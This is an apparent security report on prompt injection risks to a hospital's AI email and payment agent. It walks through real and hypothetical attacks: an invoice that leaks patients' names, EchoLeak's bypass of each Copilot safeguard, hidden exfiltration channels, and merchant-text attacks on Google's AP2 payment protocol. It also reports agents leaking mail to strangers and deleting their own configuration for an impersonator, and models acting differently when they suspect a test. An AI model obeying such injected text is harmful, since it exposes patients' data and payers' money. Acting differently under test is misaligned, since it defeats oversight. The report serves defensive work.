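Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Many have used the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which grew out of a competition with 1.8 million submissions. ART covers harms such as breaches of confidentiality and unauthorised payments. The organisers keep most of the benchmark private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers but also harder for outsiders to check the results.

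ART may be losing its usefulness for the best models, because attack success rates near zero make it hard to distinguish one new model from the next. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and nearly zero even after 100. The single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 18%.

Anthropic's recent cards also use Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates within 15 attempts were 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

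GPT-5.6 Sol scored much better in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that it failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results equivalent to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87% for the newer GPT-6 Sol. Indirect attacks, the hospital's main worry, succeeded far more often than direct ones against both models.

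GPT-5.6 Sol has three published attack success rates for indirect injection: 3.77% from OpenAI, 20.0% on the IPI benchmark and 33.3% on FrontierBreach. These don't necessarily conflict, since the attacks, tasks and number of tries all differed. Claude Opus 5 also did worse on FrontierBreach than on the IPI benchmark, at 10.0% compared with 2.0%. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, with about a third of its rate on FrontierBreach and a tenth on the IPI benchmark. A buyer can probably trust such rankings more than the rates themselves. OpenAI likewise calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits Astra's lower rate on FrontierBreach.

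Some of the best results come from testing a whole product rather than the model alone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports an attack success rate of 0% for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, with added software that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without that software, the rate was 3.7%, and a hospital that runs the same model in its own harness may not have it. A result of 0% on 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% on similar ones.

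Models may also behave differently under test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured attack success rate will be lower than the rate in real use.

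### What happens after 200 messages

A low rate per message can still mean a high risk over time. Suppose the hospital receives 200 hostile messages, and each has a 1% chance of success whatever happens to the others. The 1% is only an assumption. The chance that every message fails is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

The formula assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently of the others, but real attacks often share a trick. Researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH compared two automated attack tools, which found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. New attacks hijacked a model trained on the larger collection on up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for a model trained on the smaller one. The researchers suspect that the tools keep reusing a successful trick with different wording, so thousands of attacks may represent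 only a few ideas.

This kind of repetition lowers the chance of at least one success. If the 200 messages are rewordings of four tricks, 50 of each, and each trick has a 1% chance of working in every wording and otherwise fails in all of them, the hospital's chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4%. The average number of successful messages is still two, as in the independent case, but successes come in batches of 50. A breach is therefore less likely but much worse when it happens, and the same trick may also work on other hospitals that use the same product.

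Tests show the same effect in a weaker form. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. For Claude Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, the rate rose from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15, compared with about 3.0% if attempts were independent. This is probably because attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost always fail in others, where further attempts add little.

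An attacker who learns from failures raises the risk, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Cisco found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time in a single message and 24.68% over a conversation. Those were direct attacks, in which the attacker could read each reply and adjust. Someone who emails the hospital's agent usually gets much less feedback, though a payment notice or an automatic reply would provide some.

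The 87% figure is therefore probably too high for a batch of similar messages from someone who cannot see the results, but it could be too low for a patient attacker who can practise on a copy of the agent. In either case, the hospital also needs to know how many hostile messages to expect.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. A program looked for common injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the results, and people checked what remained. A simple search mostly found articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so counting its results without checking them could exaggerate the problem.

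Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI-generated answers, or requests for AI systems to stay away. Google found a small number meant to steal data and some meant to delete files, but most looked like crude experiments. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not say how many it found, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

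The search did not cover email or most social media. It could also miss injections that avoid familiar phrases, which is a serious gap because many of the successful attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* were subtly worded. The 32% therefore measures growth in the most recognisable attacks on one part of the internet.

*Notes from Underground*, published by the security company Proofpoint in July 2026, found advertisements for prompt injection tools on closed criminal forums. The tools put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, and subscriptions started at about $150 a month. News reports that summer about criminals selling such tools trace back to this research. They include Tarre (2026), *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, published on 30 July, and Underhill (2026), *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, so these articles do not add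 independent evidence.

An advertisement for a tool does not show that the tool works. Proofpoint describes the techniques as experimental and doubts whether an agent would obey the hidden text in one of the PDFs. It suggests that most criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. It does point to one real case, described in *Fooling AI Agents* by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, in which a scam page contained hidden text meant to get the page past an AI ad reviewer.

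In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims. Darktrace and Proofpoint both sell protection against such attacks, so their reports of limited harm are more believable. Still, the true number is probably higher, because a successful attack can leave the user with a normal-looking reply. If an injected email changed a supplier's bank details, a hospital might notice only when the supplier asked for its money, and might then record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

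## Email access

Anyone can write to an agent's mailbox, so attackers can use it to send the agent malicious instructions, including instructions to email data out. The hospital's supplier mailbox also holds years of invoices, bank details and contracts, and probably a few patients' names that should not have been emailed. Many mailboxes also receive password resets and login codes, so an attacker who controls the mail may be able to take over other accounts. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes researchers hiding instructions in an email that Anthropic's browser agent read, and gaining control of accounts on several other platforms.

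### From an invoice to a patient's record

Suppose a thief wants patient data and knows which company makes the hospital's hip implants. The attack could go like this:

1. The thief emails an invoice that looks like the manufacturer's. The covering text makes a false claim about hospital procedure, namely that payment correspondence must identify the operation behind each device.
2. The next morning, the agent fetches its unread mail, and the harness adds the thief's text to the context.
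3. The agent runs the reconciliation script, as it does for every implant invoice. The invoice lists a common device and a recent date, so the script finds possible matches and prints the patients' names.
4. The agent writes to the thief's address about the invoice and includes the names.
5. The harness attaches the mailbox token, and the mail server sends the message. The daily report lists one more supplier query.

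The attacker never logs in, and the agent makes only the kinds of tool calls it makes every morning. But the hospital has now disclosed regulated data to an outsider and may have to notify patients and regulators.

The hospital has three chances to stop this. It could rely on the model's judgement to reject the claim about procedure. Without relying on that judgement, it could also limit the script's output to "match" or "no match", or use software to check the recipient and contents of the outgoing message.

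### Testing the lethal trifecta

This theft needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and outward communication. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 earlier cases in products from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Slack, starting in April 2023. The developers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The models remained as vulnerable to prompt injection as before, but ordinary software can control the routes by which data leaves.

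Completely removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but half-measures leave gaps.

To remove **untrusted content**, the hospital could let the agent read mail only from approved senders, but this would not stop attacks that arrive by other routes, such as web pages. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit of Perplexity's AI browser before its launch. The auditors planted text in web pages that made the browser's agent open the user's Gmail and send the contents to an address they controlled.

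Removing private data is difficult because the mailbox is private, and doing so does not stop attacks that aim to mislead someone. ReversingLabs describes a laboratory test by the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email changed an AI-written summary without any sign to the reader. The assistant could only summarise, but a clerk who trusts a false summary may still pay a fake invoice.

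Withholding permission to send email might not be enough to remove the hospital agent's **outward communication**, although this looks like the easiest option. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send email on its own, but researchers still got data out of it.

According to the AI Agent Knowledge Base, a wiki, Meta's security researchers turned the trifecta into a "Rule of Two". An agent may have two of three such properties in a session, but an agent with all three should not run autonomously. The hospital's agent breaks this rule because it has all three and runs on a schedule every morning.

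### EchoLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with internal documents. If it did, it followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The employee's software then tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything, or even open the email.

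Microsoft had safeguards against this. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the attack got past each one:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the email read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. One of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other addresses on request.
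- Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email asked it not to mention the message.

Each safeguard was reasonable, but the attackers needed only one gap in each. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. Ravia believes that no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack. A hospital using Copilot would have depended entirely on Microsoft to find and fix the problem.

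A similar flaw in Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, shows why lists of approved sites need care. PromptArmor found that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including medical and financial ones, to an attacker's Google Form. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) traces this to a rule that let the app load images from a Google domain. Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data sent in image requests. This too was a demonstration, and Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly. In both cases, the approved site belonged to a reputable company but also offered a service that would pass data to a stranger.

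### Other exits

A company that disables sending and image loading still has several exits to consider:

- **Links.** *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which the assistant hid mailbox data in a link, using characters the user could not see. The data left only if the user clicked. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.
- **Web requests by the agent.** In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool visit a web address that contained data from the user's Gmail. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company watching its own network might have seen nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* dates the fix to August 2025.
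- **Drafts.** Researchers at the security company PortSwigger attacked the Gmail connector for Anthropic's Cowork agent. According to Hexnode, their email made the agent find a login token for the chat service Slack and put it in a formatted draft. When the user opened the draft, the formatting could trigger a request that sent the token to an outside server.
- **Calendar invitations.** An invitation carries its description to everyone on the guest list, so an agent that can invite outsiders can send them text.
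- **Forwarding rules.** An agent that can change mailbox settings could create a rule that copies future messages to an outsider. The rule would keep working after the agent stopped, and even after the hospital deleted the email that caused it.

The Hacker News' *New CSS attacks can break webmail* (2026) attributes the draft attack to a flaw in how Gmail cleaned up formatted messages. The weakness was therefore partly in conventional mail software, so fixing the model alone would not have removed it.

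### Manus: when an email becomes a program

The cases so far ended with stolen data, but in autumn 2026 the security firm Salt Labs reported that an email could make the AI agent Manus run a program. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* explains that Manus spotted a hidden prompt in a test email and warned the user, but the researchers concluded that it had already begun to follow the email's instructions when a separate security mechanism stopped it. They wondered what would happen if that mechanism did not recognise the danger.

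A test email contained harmless code disguised with a rarely used encoding. Manus ran the code on its server while decoding the email and warned the user only afterward, when a real attacker's program would already have started.

This was a demonstration, which the researchers reported through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works. The finding still matters to the hospital because its agent also has both a mailbox and a terminal, so letting the agent read an email could let the sender run commands. It also shows that an administrator should ask when a warning appears, as well as whether one does.

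### Barracuda: one email, two targets

Criminals have begun to try similar ideas. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports a real campaign that the email security company Barracuda described on 7 October. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It carried a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen credentials, along with hidden text intended to make an AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. The assistant's summary might then persuade a recipient who had ignored the email to open it.

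Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI summarising it to add a fake priority task to change a vendor's payment details. The attack needs neither private data nor permission to send, since an employee makes the payment.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails, so the method was not new in October. These reports are good evidence that criminals are trying the method, but they don't show how often it works.

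The same caution applies to a related trick called text salting, in which phishers hide long passages of harmless text in an email to mislead the filter that screens it. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda counted more than a million such emails, but these were attempts and did not necessarily succeed. The security company Sublime found a romance novel hidden in one phishing email, but its engineer told IT Brew, in *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, that the team had not seen the trick work.

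### Agents of Chaos

An attacker may not need hidden text if the agent will help anyone who asks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, chat access, memory and terminals, and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and most of the attacks came from other people.

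In one case, a researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash supplied nine that were also unrelated to him.

Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email. When asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The agent's caution depended on how the request was worded, even though the data was equally sensitive in both cases. A hospital's agent could therefore refuse every obvious request for patient data during testing and still have a serious leak.

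The most complete takeover happened on the chat service Discord. An attacker changed their display name to match the owner's. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. The agent deleted its memory and configuration files and gave the attacker administrative access.

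The display name in an email is just as easy to change. The hospital's agent also starts each morning with a fresh context, so unless it keeps a record of suspicious senders, it won't recognize an attacker it refused the day before.

The agents resisted other attacks. Two of them rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Their success was partly luck, because they confirmed the owner's identity by asking the Discord account that was supposedly compromised. Another agent refused to alter stored emails despite repeated attempts to persuade it.

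Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, not measuring how often they occur. Their agents also had unusually broad permissions, including unrestricted terminals, and anyone in the study could chat with them directly. The hospital therefore can't use the study to estimate how likely a leak is, but the study does show that a polite request from the wrong person can be enough to cause one.

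### Controls on sending and display

**Drafts only** is a common setting at cautious companies, where the agent writes messages and a person sends them. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) describes a similar check in Anthropic's assistant, which can send, reply and forward in Gmail but asks first unless the user turns that off. In the hospital example, a clerk who read the draft carefully would see the patients' names and stop it, but one with 50 routine drafts to send might miss them. The PortSwigger demonstration also shows that a formatted draft can leak before anyone sends it, so the agent should write drafts in plain text.

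**Fixed recipients** offer firmer protection. The mail server could refuse any message from the agent unless the recipient's address is in the verified supplier file. In the hospital example, the thief's address would not be in the file, so the server would block the message even if the thief had completely fooled the model. The restriction also has to cover copied recipients, calendar guests and forwarding rules. It fails if the agent can edit the supplier file, because an attacker could have the agent add an address and then send email to it. A person would need to add new suppliers, which seems like little extra work.

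This control limits where the agent can send data but not what it sends. The agent could still email patients' names to a genuine supplier that has no right to them. A fixed template would help. Most payment notices need only an invoice number, an amount and a date, and software can fill in those fields without letting the agent write anything else.

**Blocking automatic links and images** would have stopped the no-click version of EchoLeak and the Superhuman leak. The safest way to do this is to display the agent's output as plain text, with no exceptions for approved sites. Blocking links and images would not have stopped ShadowLeak, where the agent made the web request itself. To prevent that, a company would have to remove the agent's web access or limit the sites it can reach.

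Using separate agents to read and send mail is more thorough, but it requires redesigning the system.

### Why an authentic sender can still be dangerous

SPF, DKIM and DMARC are standard email authentication checks. Together they let the hospital's mail server confirm that the domain in the sender's address authorised the message. They are worth having because they make it much harder to forge the implant manufacturer's real address, but they don't check whether the message contains a prompt injection.

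An attacker can register a lookalike domain and pass every check for it. An honest supplier can forward a document that someone else has tampered with. Worst of all, an attacker can break into a real supplier's mailbox and send email from it.

Barracuda tried something like this last option in a controlled simulation in August 2026. Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes how the attacker started with one compromised employee account and used Copilot to identify the chief executive and write a convincing phishing email. After taking over the chief executive's account, the attacker had Copilot find a pending payment of $247,500, then asked the finance team to change the bank details, which it did. A forwarding rule diverted the team's replies, so the chief executive never saw them. According to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*,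 security systems missed the attack because every message came from a legitimate, authenticated account.

The attacker used the assistant through a stolen account and gave it orders directly, so this was not prompt injection. But the final email fooled people who knew the sender, and an accounts-payable agent would have had no more reason to doubt it. A change of bank details should therefore be confirmed through another channel, such as a call to a phone number the hospital already has.

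### Detectors

A detector tries to recognise malicious mail before it does harm. The simplest step, which Barracuda recommends, is to remove hidden text and invisible characters before the agent reads a message, so that it reads roughly what a person would see. This would weaken many of the attacks above, but not one like EchoLeak, whose email was written openly as an instruction to a colleague.

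Beyond that, a detector has to assess meaning. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) follows an attack through its stages instead of only checking whether an email looks malicious. It assesses whether the text would get past defences, whether it would trigger a tool call, and whether that call would have the recipient and contents the attacker wanted. It also compares the user's request with any action requested in the email.

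They trained it partly on about 460,000 attacks from a public contest against a simulated email assistant. Only 0.72% of those attacks achieved their full goal. The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

With a strict setting that kept false alarms low, the new detector averaged 0.406 out of a possible 1 across five tests, clearly better than the 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors. But some of its results were very poor. On one set of 1,272 attacks, it caught 2.33%, or about 30. A more sensitive setting caught all of them but also flagged 28% of a set of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. Invoices are full of instructions to pay, so a hospital might see many such false alarms.

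A general-purpose language model, judging the same texts without special training, caught about 75% of those 1,272 attacks with few false alarms and had a higher average F1 score. The specialised detector is cheaper and can run on the hospital's own machines, which matters if the emails contain patient data. But an attacker who knows how it works can weaken it by adding carefully chosen harmless words. The team has not yet tested the detector in a live agent.

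Detectors also become less accurate as attacks change. When Hashmi and colleagues trained a simpler model on the contest's first phase and tested it on the second, its F1 score for predicting fully successful attacks fell to zero. A vendor that tests its product on a random sample of old attacks would miss this problem. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. Even if a product did catch 95% in use, about ten of every 200 hostile emails would get through.

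Predictions about later stages held up better. Once the assistant had made a tool call, a model could predict whether the recipient was the one the attacker wanted with an F1 score of 0.939, even on the later attacks. That score probably overstates how well the model predicts. On another measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the same model scored only 0.625, which suggests that the recipient was nearly always the attacker's choice and the model could get a high F1 score by predicting that every time. The hospital doesn't need this prediction, because software can look up the recipient in the supplier file when the agent tries to send a message.

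## Payment access

An email can trick a hospital's AI agent into paying a thief, and the bank may see nothing wrong with the payment. The bank can check the login and the account's limits, but it doesn't know what the hospital owes or to whom.

### Authenticated, authorised, intended and correct

A payment is **authenticated** if the bank or card network has verified the credential submitted with it. It is **authorised** if the account's rules allow it. It is **intended** if the people responsible for the money wanted that payment. It is **correct** if the hospital owes that amount to the owner of the receiving account.

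A thief could copy the implant manufacturer's £4,180 invoice, replace the account number and add a note that the manufacturer has changed banks. The agent could then act on the note and write a payment call.

- The payment is authenticated, because the harness logs in to the bank portal with the hospital's real credentials.
- It is authorised, because the hospital allows the agent to pay supplier invoices of this size.
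- It is not intended, because the finance team wanted to pay the manufacturer.
- It is not correct, because the hospital owes the thief nothing and still owes the manufacturer £4,180.

A payment can also be intended but incorrect. For example, the finance team may intend to pay a bill for six implants when the manufacturer delivered five. If the agent pays a genuine bill that the team had told it to hold, the payment is correct but unintended.

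A bank can check the credential and the account's rules against its own records. To check the rest, someone has to look at the finance team's request, the purchase order and the delivery note. (Payment law has its own definition of an authorised payment, which affects who bears the loss.)

### Four ways for an agent to pay

| Method | What a fooled agent could do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
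| Stored card number | Spend at any merchant that takes the card, or leak the number | The card's overall limit and the issuer's fraud checks |
| Virtual card | Spend up to a small limit, perhaps at one merchant | The issuer declines anything outside the card's rules |
| Bank portal session | Anything the login permits, which may include adding payees | The portal's payment limits, verified payees and any second approver |
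| Signed mandates | Buy anything that fits the signed limits | Merchants and payment providers check the signatures and limits |

A stored card number is the weakest choice, because a thief who gets it can use it without the agent. A virtual card is a separate number that the issuer creates for a narrow purpose, such as paying one supplier for one month, so a thief can do much less with it.

A bank portal session is the period after login when the bank accepts commands without asking for the password again. It is often the most powerful of the four, and bank transfers are generally harder to reverse than card payments. The portal is safer if the agent's login cannot add or edit payees. For small bills, a virtual card for each supplier is probably the hospital's best option today.

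### How Google's payment protocol works

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases made through agents. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user or merchant has authorised. The signature lets others check who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since.

The first version had three mandates. Suppose the finance team asks an agent to buy a label printer for no more than £150:

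1. **Intent mandate.** The agent writes down its understanding of the request, including the kind of product, any conditions and an expiry time, and the user signs it. This matters most when the user will be away at the time of purchase.
2. The agent searches merchants' catalogues and assembles a cart. The chosen merchant signs the cart as a promise to supply those goods on those terms.
3. A credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies a payment method as a reference or in encrypted form, so the agent need not see the card number.
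4. **Cart mandate.** A trusted screen shows the user the final cart. The user approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the user's device signs it.
5. **Payment mandate.** This record tells the card network and the card's issuer that an agent took part and whether a person was present.
6. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and may first ask the user for extra proof of identity.

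Version 0.2, from April 2026, changed the names and some of the structure. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate, which covers how they pay. Each can be open or closed. A closed mandate approves one exact purchase, as the cart mandate did. An open mandate sets limits for an agent that will act alone, as the intent mandate did. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself, and the merchant and the credential provider check them against the user's limits.

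Both closed mandates contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the checkout that the merchant signed. If an attacker attaches the payment mandate to another purchase, the hashes won't match and the payment should fail. The screen that collects the user's approval must also run on ordinary software, with no language model.

None of this stops an attacker from influencing the agent before anyone signs. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. An agent may choose badly, but the checks on the mandate should keep the worst case within the user's limits. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an open payment mandate can restrict the payees, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the dates and how often the agent may pay.

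This premise is sensible given the evidence on prompt injection, but it relies heavily on the limits. Someone has to set limits that reflect what the user wants, and other parties have to enforce them.

AP2 would also cover only some of the hospital's payments. The hospital pays its larger bills by bank transfer, and AP2's documentation lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard, can carry AP2 mandates, but under its specification they are active only if both the merchant and the agent's platform support them. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards.

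### Attacks before the signature

The first published attacks on AP2 were small experiments. In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Gupta built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it one task, to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. They ran ten trials under each condition. In their "Branded Whisper" attack, a merchant hid an instruction in a product description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, which it never did without the attack. In six of the ten trials with the attack, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

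In their "Vault Whisper" attack, a malicious user talked the agent into retrieving another customer's data. This worked twice in ten trials.

Ten trials of one task are too few to establish a success rate, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The ranking attack also ended before a purchase, and the user would still have seen the cart before approving it. However, the experiment did show that valid signatures are not evidence of a sound choice.

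In August 2026, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues published *Beyond the Mandate*, a much broader study of AP2 version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them High in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to attack, so they built their own.

One demonstration began with a user who wanted a camera for no more than $50 and planned to leave the agent to buy it:

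1. A software update had loosened the instructions of a helper agent that compares each mandate with the user's request. It now accepted differences that seemed to have a good reason.
2. A malicious merchant's catalogue claimed that a $50 purchase might need up to $80 of "headroom", and that the payee would be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's quotation tool returned a range of $50 to $80 and named no payee. The shopping agent copied this into the open mandate, so the maximum became $80 and the payee restriction disappeared.
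4. The approval screen presented the $80 as headroom, and the user signed.
5. The merchant charged $80 for the same camera.

Every signature was valid, and the limit capped the overcharge at $30, but the merchant had in effect set that limit. Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen reject any maximum above the user's stated figure. It would also reject a missing payee restriction unless the user had explicitly approved the omission. Ordinary software can make both checks if it takes the user's figure from a record the agent cannot change.

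Another demonstration used a confused deputy attack. Several companies' agents shared one set of tools, and a competitor registered a tool with a name similar to that of the real price-quote tool. The competitor received some of the requests and learned live transaction numbers from them. It then used those numbers to call tools reserved for the credential provider, which accepted the calls because they came through a legitimate channel.

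The High ratings need some care. Aviv and colleagues scored each threat with the formula

score = (CVSS + AARS) ÷ 2 × 0.97,

where CVSS is a standard severity score for software flaws and AARS adds up risk factors specific to agents, such as tool use. Poisoning the agent's context before signing has a CVSS of 8.3 and an AARS of 6.5, which gives 7.2. The High band starts at 7.0, so a half-point reduction in one AARS factor would move this threat to Medium. The scores also assume that the company has no defences, and they don't estimate how often attacks happen.

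### Three attacks through merchant text

In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran larger tests on the sample shopping agent that ships with AP2. Their user is honest and their attacker is a merchant who controls only its own product text and carts. They tested three attacks:

- **Vault Whisper** makes the agent fetch another customer's payment details. It succeeded in 90% of 50 trials.
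- **Branded Whisper** makes the agent assemble a cart that differs from what the merchant displayed, for instance with an extra item or a higher price. It succeeded in 56% of 50 trials.
- **Selection Whisper** makes a false factual claim, for instance that the cheaper product has been discontinued and a dearer one replaces it. The agent recommended the dearer product in 73.3% of 90 trials.

The 90% and 56% figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agents' documented default. The 73.3% figure is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The false claim worked on the older model only 23.3% of the time, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer against this attack.

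These results are for attacks the researchers had already improved. Over three rounds of rewording, Vault Whisper rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and Branded Whisper from 14% to 34% to 56%. A merchant's first attempt would probably do worse, but a patient merchant could reword the attack in the same way.

The 90% also reflects the sample wallet as much as the model, because the wallet returned payment details for whatever email address the agent supplied. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that correctly checking that the address belongs to the logged-in user would stop the leak. The wallet leaked a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which a thief could not use to buy anything. The protocol's vendor accepted the researchers' report as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix.

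Selection Whisper's success is harder to attribute to a missing check. The attack succeeded 23.3% to 73.3% of the time on 17 versions of Google's models and 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 6.5%). Claude tended to check availability with the merchant, suggest another product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

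Louck and colleagues conclude that a buyer cannot purchase resistance to prompt injection, because a model's price, vendor and general ability don't predict it. That is a fair warning for AP2's maintainers, who cannot dictate which models other companies use. But a hospital can test several models on its own invoices and choose the most resistant.

### Why a false fact is harder to stop than a command

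Developers train models to distrust instructions in outside text, so a well-trained model can reject a product description's order to buy the more expensive printer. But if the description lists the cheaper printer as discontinued, it contains only a claim about stock and no order to reject. The agent can't ignore all such claims, because it needs them to shop and many are true.

If an agent is asked to buy a printer and reads a false claim that the cheap one is unavailable, it can reasonably choose the more expensive one. The claim doesn't change the agent's task, so it resembles an ordinary lie to a buyer. A human buyer might also believe it, though a careful one would look elsewhere before spending more.

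Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (about 8%) and acted on a false factual claim in 9 of 32 (28%). These rates are only roughly comparable because the scenarios differed. Across 27 models from six organisations, models acted on false claims 71.8% of the time, though Claude Opus 5 acted on none of the 32 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted on only one.

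The effect of such a claim also depends on how it enters the context. When Louck and colleagues pasted one into Google's consumer assistant, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When it fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so when the sentence was removed from the page. A filter on what users type therefore gives little protection to an agent that reads suppliers' documents.

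A thief may send a hospital's finance team an invoice with a false notice that a supplier has changed banks. Real suppliers also change banks, so the hospital cannot train its agent to ignore such notices. It has to verify them through a source other than the invoice.

### What A-VIP blocks and what it flags

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks compare records rather than detect malicious merchant text.

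To stop the Vault Whisper attack, A-VIP does not let the agent name the customer. The agent supplies a session number, which the system uses to identify the logged-in customer. The system then returns a single-use token valid for one cart and one merchant. A malicious merchant therefore cannot trick the agent into naming the wrong customer.

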